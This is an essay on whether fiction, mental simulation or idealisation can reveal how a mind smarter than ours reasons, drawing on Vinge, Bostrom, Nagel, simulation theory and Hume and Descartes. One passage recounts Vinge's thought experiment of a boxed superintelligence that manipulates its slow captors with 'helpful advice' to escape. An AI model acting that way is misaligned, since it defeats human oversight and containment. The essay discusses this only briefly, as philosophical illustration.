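# Can Fiction or Imagination Show How a Superior Mind Reasons?

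## What it would mean to know a superior mind's reasoning

People have long tried to imagine minds more capable than their own. Theologians have described how God and the angels think, novelists have invented geniuses and supermen, and forecasters now try to predict what artificial intelligence would do once it outthinks its makers. All of them have only their own minds to work with. It is an open question whether their accounts show how a superior mind reasons or only reveal something about the people who imagined it.

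Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem in his own fiction. He told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that the first story he sold in the United States was "Bookworm, Run!", which appeared in the magazine *Analog* in 1966. It was about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise the powers of an existing mind. Vinge never wrote the "important" sequel, about the first amplified human. He once tried something similar, but the editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

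Vinge told this story in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, reproduces the passage. He concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage or, failing that, show them as children, as Wilmar Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell himself did in "The Idealists". He added that a superman could also be senile, an option the television series *Quark* had used for comedy. Vinge had started "Bookworm, Run!" as a straightforward extrapolation of technology and had reached a point past which he could not extrapolate. He thought that any writer who supposes a greater-than-human intelligence reaches that point, and he called the corresponding point in history a singularity.

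The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later rephrased the lesson about characters as Vinge's Law: "Characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors." To write such a character realistically, an author would have to really know how the character would think, and for that "you'd have to be that smart yourself". The word "significantly" leaves room for a small gap, and the Arbital entry lists some devices writers use to widen it a little. The entry also gives the law a counterpart outside fiction, Vinge's Principle, which holds that nobody can exactly predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves.

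It is not obvious what makes one mind "that smart" compared with another, or what someone would need to "really know" how it thinks, though the reason sounds right on a first reading.

### Faster minds and better minds

Here, a superior mind is an agent that reasons better than the person modelling it, in one domain or in all. For example, a grandmaster is a superior mind to a club player in chess, but not necessarily in tax law.

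Most of the literature on artificial intelligence uses a stricter standard, which compares the superior mind with all of humanity. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom required an intellect that far outdoes the ablest humans in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) reserves the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, which includes both protein-folding predictors and pocket calculators. A pocket calculator is hardly an agent that reasons, but a strong chess program is a better candidate, and within chess it poses the problem of the superior mind as directly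 as a superintelligence does.

Under the relative definition, whether a mind's reasoning is intelligible also depends on who is trying to understand it. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled a friend in robotics who accepted his predictions except for the claim that the future would be unintelligible. The friend said it would be intelligible to people who were themselves becoming more intelligent, and that he intended to be one of them.

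Minds can be superior in different ways. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes two definitions from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", while a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom also lists a collective form, made up of many smaller intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do everything a collective one can, at least as well, which is one reason to treat speed and quality as the main cases.

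*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) repeats Bostrom's example of a fast mind, a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could do four years of work on a doctoral thesis in about three and a half hours, and a falling teacup would seem to it to take several hours to land. But the thesis need not contain any thought that a human could not have had. A person could learn how the emulation reasons by working through the same problem at human speed, though this would take years.

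Quality is different from speed. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. A person has thoughts that the dog would not reach at its own level of ability, however long it had. Bostrom likewise explains quality by the gap between humans and other animals.

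Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than ours "weak superhumanity" and one that differs in more than speed "strong", and he remarked that most speculation about superintelligence seems to concern the weak kind. His own argument against locking up a superintelligence uses the weak kind too. He asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and suggests that over years of their own time they could devise some "helpful advice" that would set them free. Readers can imagine being this prisoner because the prisoner is a human who thinks faster. They have no comparable way to imagine the strong kind, and Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what it would be like. According to Arbital, the novelist Larry Niven likewise observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, but that superhuman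 intelligence is still very hard to write.

The boundary between superior speed and superior quality is less clear than these examples suggest. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), points out that an agent with more time to think before each decision usually makes better decisions, so an observer might well describe a gain in speed as a gain in intelligence. A novice who knew only the rules of chess could in principle play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and assuming the best reply at each turn, a procedure known as minimax, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe. The grandmaster's advantage is therefore in principle only one of speed, though no novice could make it up this way in practice. Quality superiority has to mean having thoughts that the lesser mind could not reach within some realistic limit on time, memory and patience,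 and where to set that limit is partly a matter of choice. Hutter adds that if intelligence in some domain has a ceiling, as it does in chess, where perfect play cannot be improved, minds at the ceiling can differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

### Five kinds of access

Suppose a club player watches a grandmaster play an amateur of about her own strength. Before the first move, she is almost certain that the grandmaster will win, but she is much less sure how, and for most of the game his moves surprise her. Around move twenty, he puts a rook on a square from which it attacks nothing. She predicted this move because she has seen strong players put rooks on squares like that, but she could not have given the reason. After the game, he explains that once the queens came off, the rook would cut the enemy king off from its own pawns, and he shows the variations on a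 board. She checks each one and agrees. She now understands the idea, though she would never have found it herself. She still does not know what it is like to look at a chessboard and see what he sees.

The game separates five things that a person might know about a superior mind:

- what it is like to be that mind (its experience);
- the steps of its reasoning, before anyone has laid them out;
- its choices;
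- the results it will bring about;
- its reasoning once it has been shown.

The club player knew from the start what the result would be, and on one occasion she knew what the grandmaster would choose. She learned the reasoning only when the grandmaster explained it.

Some of the five imply others, mostly in one direction. Someone who knows every step of a deliberation, including its conclusion, also knows the choice. But someone can know the choice without knowing the steps, as the rook move shows, because a habit of noticing what strong players do can produce a correct guess with no reasons behind it. Knowing the choice doesn't guarantee knowing the result either, since a spectator who knew the grandmaster's next move might still misjudge who was winning. The result can be the easiest of the five to learn, even though it looks the most valuable, since the two players' ratings were enough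 to predict it.

The reason behind Vinge's Law concerns the steps in a superior character's thinking, while Vinge's Principle concerns a superior mind's choices. Vinge used a different test when he explained the singularity to Lightspeed. He said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain to the 21st century, Twain would understand our world after a day or two of explanation, whereas nobody could explain it to a goldfish. This tests whether someone can follow reasoning once it is shown to them, and failing it is much worse than failing to write a convincing character. An author might be unable to invent a superior mind's reasoning and still, like Twain, understand it once someone explains it.

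Vinge thought that people living before the singularity are in the goldfish's position, and he told Blaschke that the world after it is "intrinsically unknowable" to them. Campbell's letter doesn't support a claim that strong, because it concerned what an author can produce unaided. The goldfish is also an extreme comparison, since humans, unlike goldfish, have language in which things can be explained to them. But the comparison may still be right for a mind far enough above ours, and the chess example doesn't rule that out.

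### The bat

The best-known argument that humans cannot imagine what another kind of mind is like concerns experience. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) held that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like, for the organism itself, to be that organism. He assumed that bats have such experience. Most bats perceive the world chiefly by sonar, emitting rapid, high-pitched shrieks and detecting the reflections, and no human sense works that way.

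Nagel argued that a person who imagines having webbed arms, very poor eyesight and a habit of hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only "what it would be like for me to behave as a bat behaves", not what it is like for the bat. Adding to or subtracting from one's present experience does not help, because the material is still human. He allowed that the failure is a matter of degree. Blind people who find their way by the echo of a tapping cane might get somewhat closer than others, and even two people understand each other only partially.

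Nagel's argument about the bat does not show that a superior mind's reasoning is closed to us. He saw no comparable obstacle to learning about the bat's neurophysiology, and he supposed that intelligent bats or Martians might learn more about the human brain than humans ever will. How a bat judges distance is also open to study. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if an echo from a moth returns after ten milliseconds, the moth is about 1.7 metres away. A physiologist can investigate how the bat's brain uses that delay, and can predict when the bat will turn, without any idea of how the moth seems to the bat.

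A mind's experience is harder to know the more its senses differ from ours, while its reasoning is harder to follow the more its ability exceeds ours. Bats are no cleverer than people, but their experience is out of reach because their senses are foreign to us. The club player has the same senses as the grandmaster and cannot follow him because he plays better. A superior mind might be both foreign and better, so understanding it could involve both difficulties. It might also have no experience at all. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence deliberately leaves open whether such a system is conscious. If it is not, the question of what it is like to be one has no answer, but the question of how it reaches its conclusions still does.

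The rest of this inquiry addresses the second question, about reasoning. Nagel raised a worry that applies here too. He believed there may be facts that humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because our structure does not let us use the concepts required. A superior mind that reasoned with such concepts would be hard to follow for reasons unrelated to how it feels.

### Imagining, writing fiction and forecasting

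Vinge imagined an amplified human, tried to write a story about something similar, and later published forecasts about superhuman intelligence. Success at one of these does not imply success at the others.

Imagining is the least constrained of these, because what people imagine doesn't have to match anything outside their heads unless they claim it is accurate. In a footnote, Nagel distinguishes three kinds of imagination. We imagine something perceptually by putting ourselves in a state like that of perceiving it, and sympathetically by putting ourselves in a state like the thing itself, which works only for mental states. He also mentions symbolic imagination but declines to explain it. Someone who pictures a superintelligence as an enormous glowing machine is imagining it perceptually and learns nothing about its reasoning. Someone who tries to think its thoughts is imagining it sympathetically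 and could in principle arrive at some of its steps. Supposing "an agent that always finds the best move" and asking what would follow is closer to symbolic imagination, and may give results without the reasoning steps behind them.

A fiction writer decides what happens, so a genius's plan succeeds whenever the plot requires it. But the plan also has to convince human readers, which limits the writer to reasoning that humans find convincing. Vinge told Blaschke that he found realistic stories about post-human futures very hard to write, partly because neither he nor his audience was post-human. He got around the difficulty by inventing catastrophes that set technology back and regions of the galaxy where progress can go only so far. These inventions made for good novels, but they are not evidence of what superior minds are like, and Vinge did not present them as such.

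Unlike fiction writers, forecasters cannot decide what happens, so their claims about the future can turn out to be false. In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone can check this forecast against its dates, and it requires no knowledge of how the resulting intelligence would reason. Forecasters also have a reason to consider futures they do not expect. In the Lightspeed interview, Vinge advised both scenario planners and science fiction writers to work out a plausible account of how their favoured future might fail to happen.

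People often judge one of these activities by the standards of another. In remarks that Willison (2023) reproduced, the computer scientist Donald Knuth observed that novelists had written for decades about worlds with superintelligent machines. As far as he knew, none had realised that a world of barely intelligent machines, which millions of people could use at almost no cost, would very probably come first. This would be a serious criticism of forecasts. Novelists can reply that they were choosing material for stories, and that a feeble machine makes a poor antagonist. But if they chose their subjects for that reason, the number of novels about superintelligence is no guide to what will happen or in what order.

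Sometimes a single work changes from one activity to the other partway through. Vinge told Lightspeed that Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which he considered probably the most courageous walk into the singularity in fiction, follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. Stross had said that by the time the story reached the 2070s, he was no longer seriously claiming that the future would be like the world he described.

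## Using one's own mind as a model of a better one

When the club player faces someone of her own strength, she can often guess the next move by imagining what she would play from the other side of the board. People do something similar with colleagues, customers and spouses. Philosophers call this simulation, which means predicting another mind by running one's own thinking from that mind's supposed starting point. A novelist who wants to know how a brilliant detective would solve a murder will probably try it first. Vinge's readers do it when they imagine being the prisoner of slow-thinking masters.

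### How simulation works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) also begins with a chess opponent. The player starts by pretending to have her opponent's beliefs and aims. She pretends that she wants Black to win, and if she thinks her opponent has overlooked a threat, she pretends not to have seen it either. She then decides what to do from these pretended beliefs and aims, just as she ordinarily would from her own. If she decides to move the bishop, she attributes that decision to her opponent and waits for the bishop to move. Advocates of simulation theory often say that her thinking runs "off-line", because the decision does not lead her to act.

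Even when one ordinary person simulates another, the simulator has to set up the right starting point. Developmental psychologists study this with a puppet called Maxi. In the version Davies (1994) recounts in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play, and his mother then moves it to a cupboard. When an experimenter asks where Maxi will look, five-year-olds point to the box, but children of three to four point to the cupboard, where they know the chocolate is. Simulation theorists say this is because the older children have learned to pretend to be someone who knows less than they do. Davies thinks their opponents can explain the result about equally well.

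Those opponents hold what philosophers call the theory theory, the view that people predict each other by using general knowledge about minds that they mostly could not put into words. This knowledge might include the principle that someone who wants a result, and believes that an action will bring it about, will decide on that action if nothing else interferes. Rebecca Saxe, a critic of the simulation view, compares such knowledge in *Against Simulation* (2005) to a theory of physics, which people could build up from observation, inference and instruction. To predict how an aeroplane will behave in a storm, an engineer can calculate from aerodynamic theory, or she can put a model of the aeroplane in a wind tunnel and watch. Simulation is like the second method, with the predictor's own mind as the model.

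Someone with a theory of chess players can predict that a player who is ahead will exchange pieces, because players who are ahead usually do, without considering whether the exchange is good. Someone who simulates the player has to judge the exchange, because she is asking what she would play herself.

The modern debate dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately proposed versions of the simulation view, and Alvin Goldman joined them in 1989. In *Replication and Functionalism*, a reprint of her 1986 paper, Heal (2003) complains that her opponents treat other people like stars, clouds or geological formations, complicated objects whose insides we can only guess at. Goldman and Gordon disagree about how simulation works. Goldman thinks the simulator must notice her own pretended decision, classify it, and then judge that the other person has made the same one.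 In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) finds this needlessly elaborate. He argues that the brain starts by assuming that everyone acts on the same facts, and corrects this only when someone's behaviour doesn't fit. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the last and records only the changes. He thinks the method worked well in small groups whose members had much in common, but needs extensive corrections for people from distant cultures.

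Goldman also stated when a simulation can be accurate without a theory. As Davies quotes him, the process driving the simulation must be the same as, or relevantly similar to, the process driving the other mind, and the two must start from similar states. If both conditions hold, the simulator will reach the same result as the other person, even if she has no idea how either mind works.

Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could simulate another mind without a theory. He said that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he asked why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that people do need a theory to simulate something radically unlike themselves, but that human beings are similar enough to simulate one another without one.

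As a target for simulation, a superior mind falls somewhere between a neighbour, whose mind works like ours, and a bridge, which has no mind. Goldman requires the simulator's process to resemble the target's. A mind that is merely faster than a human one meets this condition, so a patient human could simulate it slowly. A mind of superior quality fails it to the extent that it moves from one thought to the next in a better way. Such a mind may also fail Goldman's condition that the simulator start from similar mental states, if it has beliefs that the simulator cannot form.

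### Thinking about what the other person is thinking about

Heal's version of the view matters most for superior minds, because it concerns reasoning in particular. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that to think about another person's thought, one must, at least in the usual and central cases, use the same skills one would use to think it oneself. On her view, knowing about bank rates helps in predicting what someone will think about bank rates, though it is no help in dealing with babies. On the picture behind the theory theory, it would be equally little help with either, because thoughts belong to a separate subject, psychology.

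Heal's argument relies on a comparison with "what if" questions. Someone who can judge that the river has risen, and that the bridge is therefore unsafe, uses the same ability to work out what would follow if the river rose. Nobody supposes that this requires one theory about actual rivers and another about possible ones. Heal thinks we use the same ability to predict what a neighbour will conclude when he believes that the river has risen. This takes some extra sophistication, which may include general ideas such as belief and desire. Heal is also willing to grant the theory theorist some general truths, for example that beliefs and desires tend to lead to action. But these truths aren't enough to predict what a person with three particular beliefs and one particular desire will decide. To do that, she says, we have to entertain the beliefs ourselves and think through what follows from them.

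A theory that settled it would have to cover everything people can think about. It would also have to specify which background facts matter to each inference and which exceptions might defeat it. Artificial intelligence researchers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Heal remarks that the theory theorist must suppose that small children have already solved it. She does not claim to have proved such a theory impossible.

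Stich and Nichols (1997) give a simpler example in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. They imagine that Stich wants to predict what Nichols will believe after adding 123, 456 and 789 on paper. Stich's obvious strategy is to do the addition himself. He gets 1,368 and predicts that Nichols will too. However much he knew about Nichols's character, he would still have to do some arithmetic. His prediction also depends on his belief that he and Nichols are about equally good at elementary mathematics.

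In *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation*, a 1998 essay, Heal (2009) calls this way of following another person's thoughts "co-cognition". She describes the term as "a fancy name for the everyday notion of thinking about the same subject matter".

Simulation can fail even when people simulate their own minds a few minutes later. Stich and Nichols describe a study in which George Loewenstein and Daniel Adler let people examine a mug, imagine owning it, and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. The experimenters then gave them the mug and offered to buy it back. People asked for more than they had predicted. Heal replies that owning a mug doesn't make it any better as a mug, so there is no intelligible reason for the higher price. She claims that simulation works only where thoughts follow from one another intelligibly.

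Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal's standard of intelligibility is too flexible. They cite a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which 96 per cent of people predicted that a traveller who misses a flight by five minutes will be more upset than one who misses it by thirty. The prediction is probably right, yet the first traveller seems to have no better reason to be upset than the mug's owner has to raise the price. This is a serious objection to Heal's account of how people predict moods and prices. It matters less for predicting good reasoning, because good reasoning is intelligible by anyone's standard. But someone simulating a superior mind may be unable to see the connections between its thoughts, however intelligible those connections are.

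### Where the simulation stops

Heal doesn't discuss reasoners who are better than the person simulating them, but a limit seems to follow from her account. If predicting someone's conclusion means working it out oneself, then simulators can predict only the conclusions they can work out themselves.

Suppose that Nichols, who is gifted at factoring numbers, has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 9,991. He notices that 9,991 is 10,000 minus 9, a difference between two squares, so it equals (100 − 3) × (100 + 3), or 97 × 103. If Stich notices this too, he has followed Nichols's reasoning. If he doesn't, he can still divide 9,991 by each prime number in turn until he reaches 97, the twenty-fifth, which divides it exactly. He will then have predicted the right answer but been wrong about how Nichols reached it. If Stich cannot do long division, he can predict only that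 Nichols will succeed.

Trial division lets someone reach by patience an answer that a better mind might reach by insight. This is possible when a slow method exists and the simulator has time to finish it, so speed superiority is a smaller obstacle to simulation than quality superiority. Time can also matter when the two minds are equally able. Stich and Nichols report Heal's point that someone predicting a decision may get it wrong just because she searches her memory for less time than the person who has to decide.

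A simulation also gives no sign that it has reached its limit. When the club player simulates the grandmaster, she settles on the best move she can find, and it feels to her just as a correct prediction would, even when he would find a better one. She may know from his rating that this will happen often, but she can't tell from the simulation on which moves.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes simulation as solving the other person's problem oneself, "with adjustments for evident disparities, e.g., in skill level". Adjusting for someone with less knowledge or skill is much easier than adjusting for someone with more, because the simulator already has more than she needs and can leave something out. Gordon gives the example of a man who walks into a puddle because he is looking at his phone. To understand him, an observer leaves the puddle out of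 her own planning. The older children did the same with Maxi and his chocolate, and the club player can do it with a beginner by ignoring a threat that a beginner would miss.

To simulate the grandmaster, she would need skill that she doesn't have. She can put less trust in her own move as a prediction of his, or bet that he will play something else, and over many games these corrections would improve her record of predicting his moves. But she still wouldn't know which other move he will play. If the grandmaster is also reasoning about her, she also has to match his depth of reasoning, the number of "I think that you think" steps he carries out.

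A person can sometimes predict a superior mind's conclusion without simulating its reasoning. *Rethinking Co-cognition* (Nichols and Stich, 1998) suggests in a note that people may assume, as a rule of thumb, that others believe what is true. This rule is more reliable when the other mind is better informed and more capable. Someone who has looked up the factors of 9,991 can confidently predict the answer that a person gifted at mental arithmetic will give. But the rule only helps someone who already knows the truth, and people usually want to know what a superior mind would think about questions they cannot answer themselves.

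Simulation requires the simulator to be like the person she simulates, but it doesn't require her beliefs to be true. Nichols and Stich observe that two followers of the same thoroughly mistaken religion could predict each other's religious beliefs very well, because they would draw the same conclusions from the same false premises. But a superior mind differs from the simulator's in exactly the respect she wants to know about.

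### Jack and Pam

Nichols and Stich used the same religion to argue that one person can follow another's thoughts without co-cognition. In their example, Pam belongs to an exotic New Age sect and talks of kongs, bekongs and nsisims. Jack is an atheist to whom all this is gibberish. Sam, a fellow believer, tells Jack that, according to Pam, a hostile bekong is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", that his kong has so far been "debinating" him from it, and that something has now happened to his karma. Jack has no idea whether Pam also believes that Sam will lose his Clear.

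Heal would say that Jack is stuck because he cannot think about the subject of Pam's thoughts. Nichols and Stich say that he just needs more information. A fourth character, Tam, tells him more of what Pam believes: kongs do not debinate anyone whose karma has gone the way Sam's has, nobody else can debinate Sam, and a hostile bekong succeeds against anyone who has not been debinated. Jack can now infer that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, even though he still doesn't know what a Clear or a bekong is.

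Nichols and Stich add Cam to answer a possible objection, that Jack and Pam do share a subject because Jack understands words such as "unless" and "only". Cam's sect uses even its logical words in a way that Jack cannot understand. Sam tells Jack that whenever members of the sect have accepted a sentence of the form "p * q" for more than three days, they also come to accept "%q", and that Cam has accepted such a sentence for weeks. Jack can work out the next sentence Cam will accept by moving the symbols around, without knowing what any of it means. Nichols and Stich conclude that he predicts Cam's belief without any co-cognition.

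They accept that co-cognition is the normal method. They write that people use it all the time and would typically be lost without it, and that nobody disagrees with Heal if that is all she means. But Jack shows that it is not the only method, which leaves open the possibility that a lesser mind could track a greater one without thinking its thoughts.

How much this helps depends on which of the two believers the superior mind resembles. Jack takes Pam's premises and draws the conclusion himself by ordinary logic, in about four steps. If Pam were a brilliant theologian whose conclusion took two hundred steps and a lemma that nobody else would think of proving, Jack could not reach it from the same premises. Nichols and Stich have removed the need for Jack to understand what Pam is talking about, but he must still reason as well as she does.

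Jack doesn't have to reason well to predict Cam, because he has a rule that takes him from one of Cam's beliefs to the next, and anyone can apply it. Given enough such rules, a dull person could in principle predict a brilliant one, as chess shows. A novice with the complete instructions of a strong chess program could work through them with pencil and paper and produce the program's moves, though a single move might take him many lifetimes. He would know every step that led to the move but might still be unable to explain why it was good. So it is logically possible for lesser minds to follow a superior mind's thinking, but they lack the information and sometimes the time.

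Jack learned from Sam and Tam what Pam and Cam believed and how Cam's sect drew conclusions. Someone trying to imagine a superior mind that nobody has met has no such informants, so she doesn't know its beliefs or its rules of inference. Any rules she invents will be ones she can think of.

Someone who can watch a superior mind can learn some rules for predicting it. The club player predicted the grandmaster's rook move the same way Jack predicted Cam, by applying a pattern whose reason she didn't know. Such patterns work in situations that resemble earlier ones. They are least reliable in a new kind of position, where the grandmaster has to work something out and his superiority matters most.

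Tam also helped Jack by picking out the handful of Pam's beliefs that bore on the question. Pam must have thousands of others. If one of them were that a kindly priest can repair a person's karma, Jack's prediction might fail. Jack therefore faces the frame problem again in another form, since he has to know that nothing else in Pam's mind would block the inference.

People normally fill gaps in their knowledge of what someone else believes with their own beliefs. In Stich and Nichols's example, Nichols has to predict who Stich would think had become president if Bill Clinton had died in office. Nichols would assume, without asking, that Stich knew who the vice president was and had no special beliefs about an impending coup. They say they know of almost no other serious proposal for how a predictor using a theory could fill in the other person's beliefs. It works well between colleagues.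 It works less well the more superior the other mind is, because more of that mind's beliefs will be things the predictor has never considered.

### Does imagining someone cleverer help?

The argument so far assumes that the simulator's ability is fixed. But pretending to be a cleverer person may make people think better, in which case they could simulate better reasoning than they usually produce. A famous experiment seemed to show something similar.

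In *The Relation Between Perception and Behavior, or How to Win a Game of Trivial Pursuit* (1998), Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg asked Dutch students to imagine a typical professor and list the professor's behaviour, lifestyle and appearance. Other students did the same for a typical secretary, and a third group did neither. Everyone then answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, which they believed were part of an unrelated study. The professor group got 59.5 per cent right, the secretary group 46.4 per cent and the third group 49.9 per cent. In a later experiment in the same paper, students who had thought about professors scored about 13 percentage points higher than students who had thought about football hooligans.

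Describing a professor could not have taught the students new facts, such as the capital of Bangladesh. If the effect was real, they must have made better use of what they already knew, perhaps by concentrating harder or trusting a half-remembered answer. Even so, a gain of this size from a few minutes of imagining would have been remarkable.

Michael O'Donnell, Leif Nelson and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison between professors and hooligans on a much larger scale. Their *Registered Replication Report* combined results from 4,493 participants at 23 laboratories, which all followed a plan fixed in advance. The original team helped to supply the procedure. By then, that team had run two unpublished studies and found a smaller overall difference of 2 to 3 points, which appeared among men (9.3 and 7.6 points) and was practically absent among women. The 23 laboratories found a difference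 of 0.14 percentage points, or about four hundredths of a question on a 30-question test, and men and women did not differ. Including the laboratories that had missed some of the entry criteria, for a total of 40 laboratories and 6,454 people, did not produce the effect either.

With a sample of that size, an effect anywhere near 13 points would have been very hard to miss, so the original result gives no support to the idea that imagining a clever person makes people cleverer. The replication does leave a narrower question open. The participants thought about a typical professor and then answered as themselves. Nobody asked them to take each question in turn and work out what a professor would say, which is what a simulator does. (Whether an AI system performs better when its user gives it an expert's role is a different question again.)

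Imagining another point of view seems to help with some tasks. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Philippe van de Calseyde and Emir Efendić (2022) asked people to estimate an unknown quantity, then to estimate it again as someone they often disagree with would. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than when people guessed twice as themselves or made the second guess as someone they often agree with. This finding is much better supported than the professor effect was, with five preregistered experiments involving 6,425 adults in the United States and Britain and more than 53,000 estimates.

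The imagined person in these experiments was not supposed to be cleverer than the participant. That probably didn't matter, because a second guess can improve the average even when it is less accurate than the first. Suppose the true figure is 60 per cent and someone's first guess is 40. If she guesses again as a like-minded friend, she might say 46, which only brings the average to 43. If she guesses as an argumentative uncle, she might say 85. That is further from the truth than her own guess, but it errs in the other direction, so the average is 62.5. If the two guesses have errors *a* and *b*, the error of their average is (*a* + *b*)/2, so errors with opposite signs partly cancel. The second guess can also make the result worse. Had her first guess been 58, the uncle's 85 would have pulled the average up to 71.5. The method helps on balance because people's first guesses are often far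 from the truth and their unaided second guesses tend to stay close to their first.

The participant came up with the uncle's guess herself, so she must already have had some reason to think the figure might be high. Pretending to be him made her use it.

Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross (2014) found a comparable gain with a task closer to ordinary reasoning. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, they asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that their partner, or a close friend's partner, had been unfaithful. They then scored how wisely people reasoned about what might happen next, based on whether they recognised the limits of their own knowledge, considered other people's perspectives, and allowed for compromise and change. Across three experiments with 693 participants, people reasoned more wisely about a friend's problem than about their own. The gap disappeared when the researchers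 told them to think about their own case from a distance, as if it were happening to someone else.

These scores measure a style of reasoning, and wise-sounding reasoning doesn't always lead to the right decision. Distance improved people's reasoning about their own problems only to the standard they already reached with a friend's. Nobody had to imagine a mind better than their own, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people reasoned better than they already could in favourable conditions.

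Both studies suggest that taking another perspective helps people use knowledge and skills they already have but would otherwise neglect. This helps a simulator. If the club player normally moves too quickly, pretending to be the grandmaster may make her slow down, look for her opponent's best reply and notice a move she would have missed. That move will be closer to the grandmaster's play than her usual one, but still one she was capable of finding.

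She may do better still by imagining a strong player she knows well. If she asks what her coach would play, she may remember that he always tells her to improve her worst-placed piece before starting an attack, and follow his advice. The advice comes from a better player and might win her the game, but he taught it to her before she tried to imagine what he would do.

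## Extending human qualities: God, angels and ideal advisers

A club player who cannot find a grandmaster's move can still describe the grandmaster. She knows what it is like to see two moves ahead, so she can say that he sees ten, or that a perfect player would see to the end of every game. She takes an ability she has and removes its limits. Unlike simulation, this method doesn't require her to think the better player's thoughts. Theologians and philosophers have long used it to describe God, and some modern philosophers use it to describe a person who knows everything relevant to their own life. They disagree about how much such descriptions tell us.

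### Where the idea of God comes from

David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), argued that all the materials of thought come from what people have sensed or felt. The mind can combine, rearrange, enlarge or shrink these materials, but it cannot add to them. Someone who thinks of a golden mountain has joined the idea of gold to the idea of a mountain. Hume held that the idea of God as infinitely intelligent, wise and good comes from reflecting on our own minds and "augmenting, without limit, those qualities of goodness and wisdom".

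Hume challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea with some other origin. He also pointed out that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so that a man born blind has no notion of colour. He thought character limits people in a similar way, though less severely: a selfish person cannot easily conceive the heights of friendship. And he readily allowed that other beings may have senses of which we can form no conception. (Whether some truths or concepts are also beyond us, a condition philosophers call cognitive closure, is a separate question.)

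On this account, the idea of God's intelligence contains human intelligence and an instruction to keep enlarging it. We can use such an instruction to identify something while knowing very little about it. For example, anyone who can count can think of a number larger than any that people have written down, without knowing whether it is odd or even.

Hume admitted one exception to his rule. Suppose a man has seen every shade of blue but one, and someone lays the others out from darkest to lightest. He will notice the gap, and Hume thought the man could probably imagine the missing shade. Hume considered the case too unusual to matter. The exception doesn't help us imagine a mind cleverer than any human's, because we know shades on both sides of the missing one but only minds below the superior one.

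A century earlier, René Descartes had argued in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) that no finite mind could have produced the idea of God. He accepted that he might have made up the idea of an angel by combining his ideas of himself, of bodies and of God. The idea of God was different because it represented more reality than he had. Descartes thought that reality comes in degrees, so a stone has more of it than the stone's shape does, and an infinite being has more than a finite one. He also held that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect, and that the cause of an idea must have at least as much as the idea represents. Since he was finite but had the idea of an infinite being, he concluded that such a being must exist and must have given him the idea.

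Descartes considered two ways he might himself have produced the idea of God. First, he might have formed the idea of the infinite by negating the finite, as people think of darkness as the absence of light. He replied that he could recognise his own doubts and deficiencies only by comparing himself with something more perfect, so the idea of the infinite had to come first. Second, his own knowledge, which was growing, might keep growing until it reached God's. He answered that knowledge that grows by degrees never becomes infinite, and that needing to grow is itself an imperfection. Hume's procedure yields a series of ever greater minds, whereas Descartes claimed to have the idea of a mind to which nothing could be added.

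The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes denied that anyone has an idea of God. His exchange with Descartes appears in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, a modernised English text from 2006. Hobbes compared the believer to a man born blind who feels the heat of a fire and learns to call its cause "fire", but has no idea what fire looks like. He asked through what idea Descartes understood the workings of God's understanding. Descartes replied that everyone perceives that he understands some things, and that by "indefinitely extending" this he can form the idea of God's understanding.

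That sounds much like Hume. In his reply to another critic, the French priest Pierre Gassendi, Descartes explained why he thought it conceded nothing. He argued that people could not enlarge human perfections unless they already had the idea of something greater. This is not convincing, because a woman who notices that she knows more than she did last year already has the idea of knowing more, and she can apply it again to the result. She also needs to understand that the series has no end. Repeated enlargement alone would not teach her that, but she understands that the whole numbers have no end without having met an infinite one.

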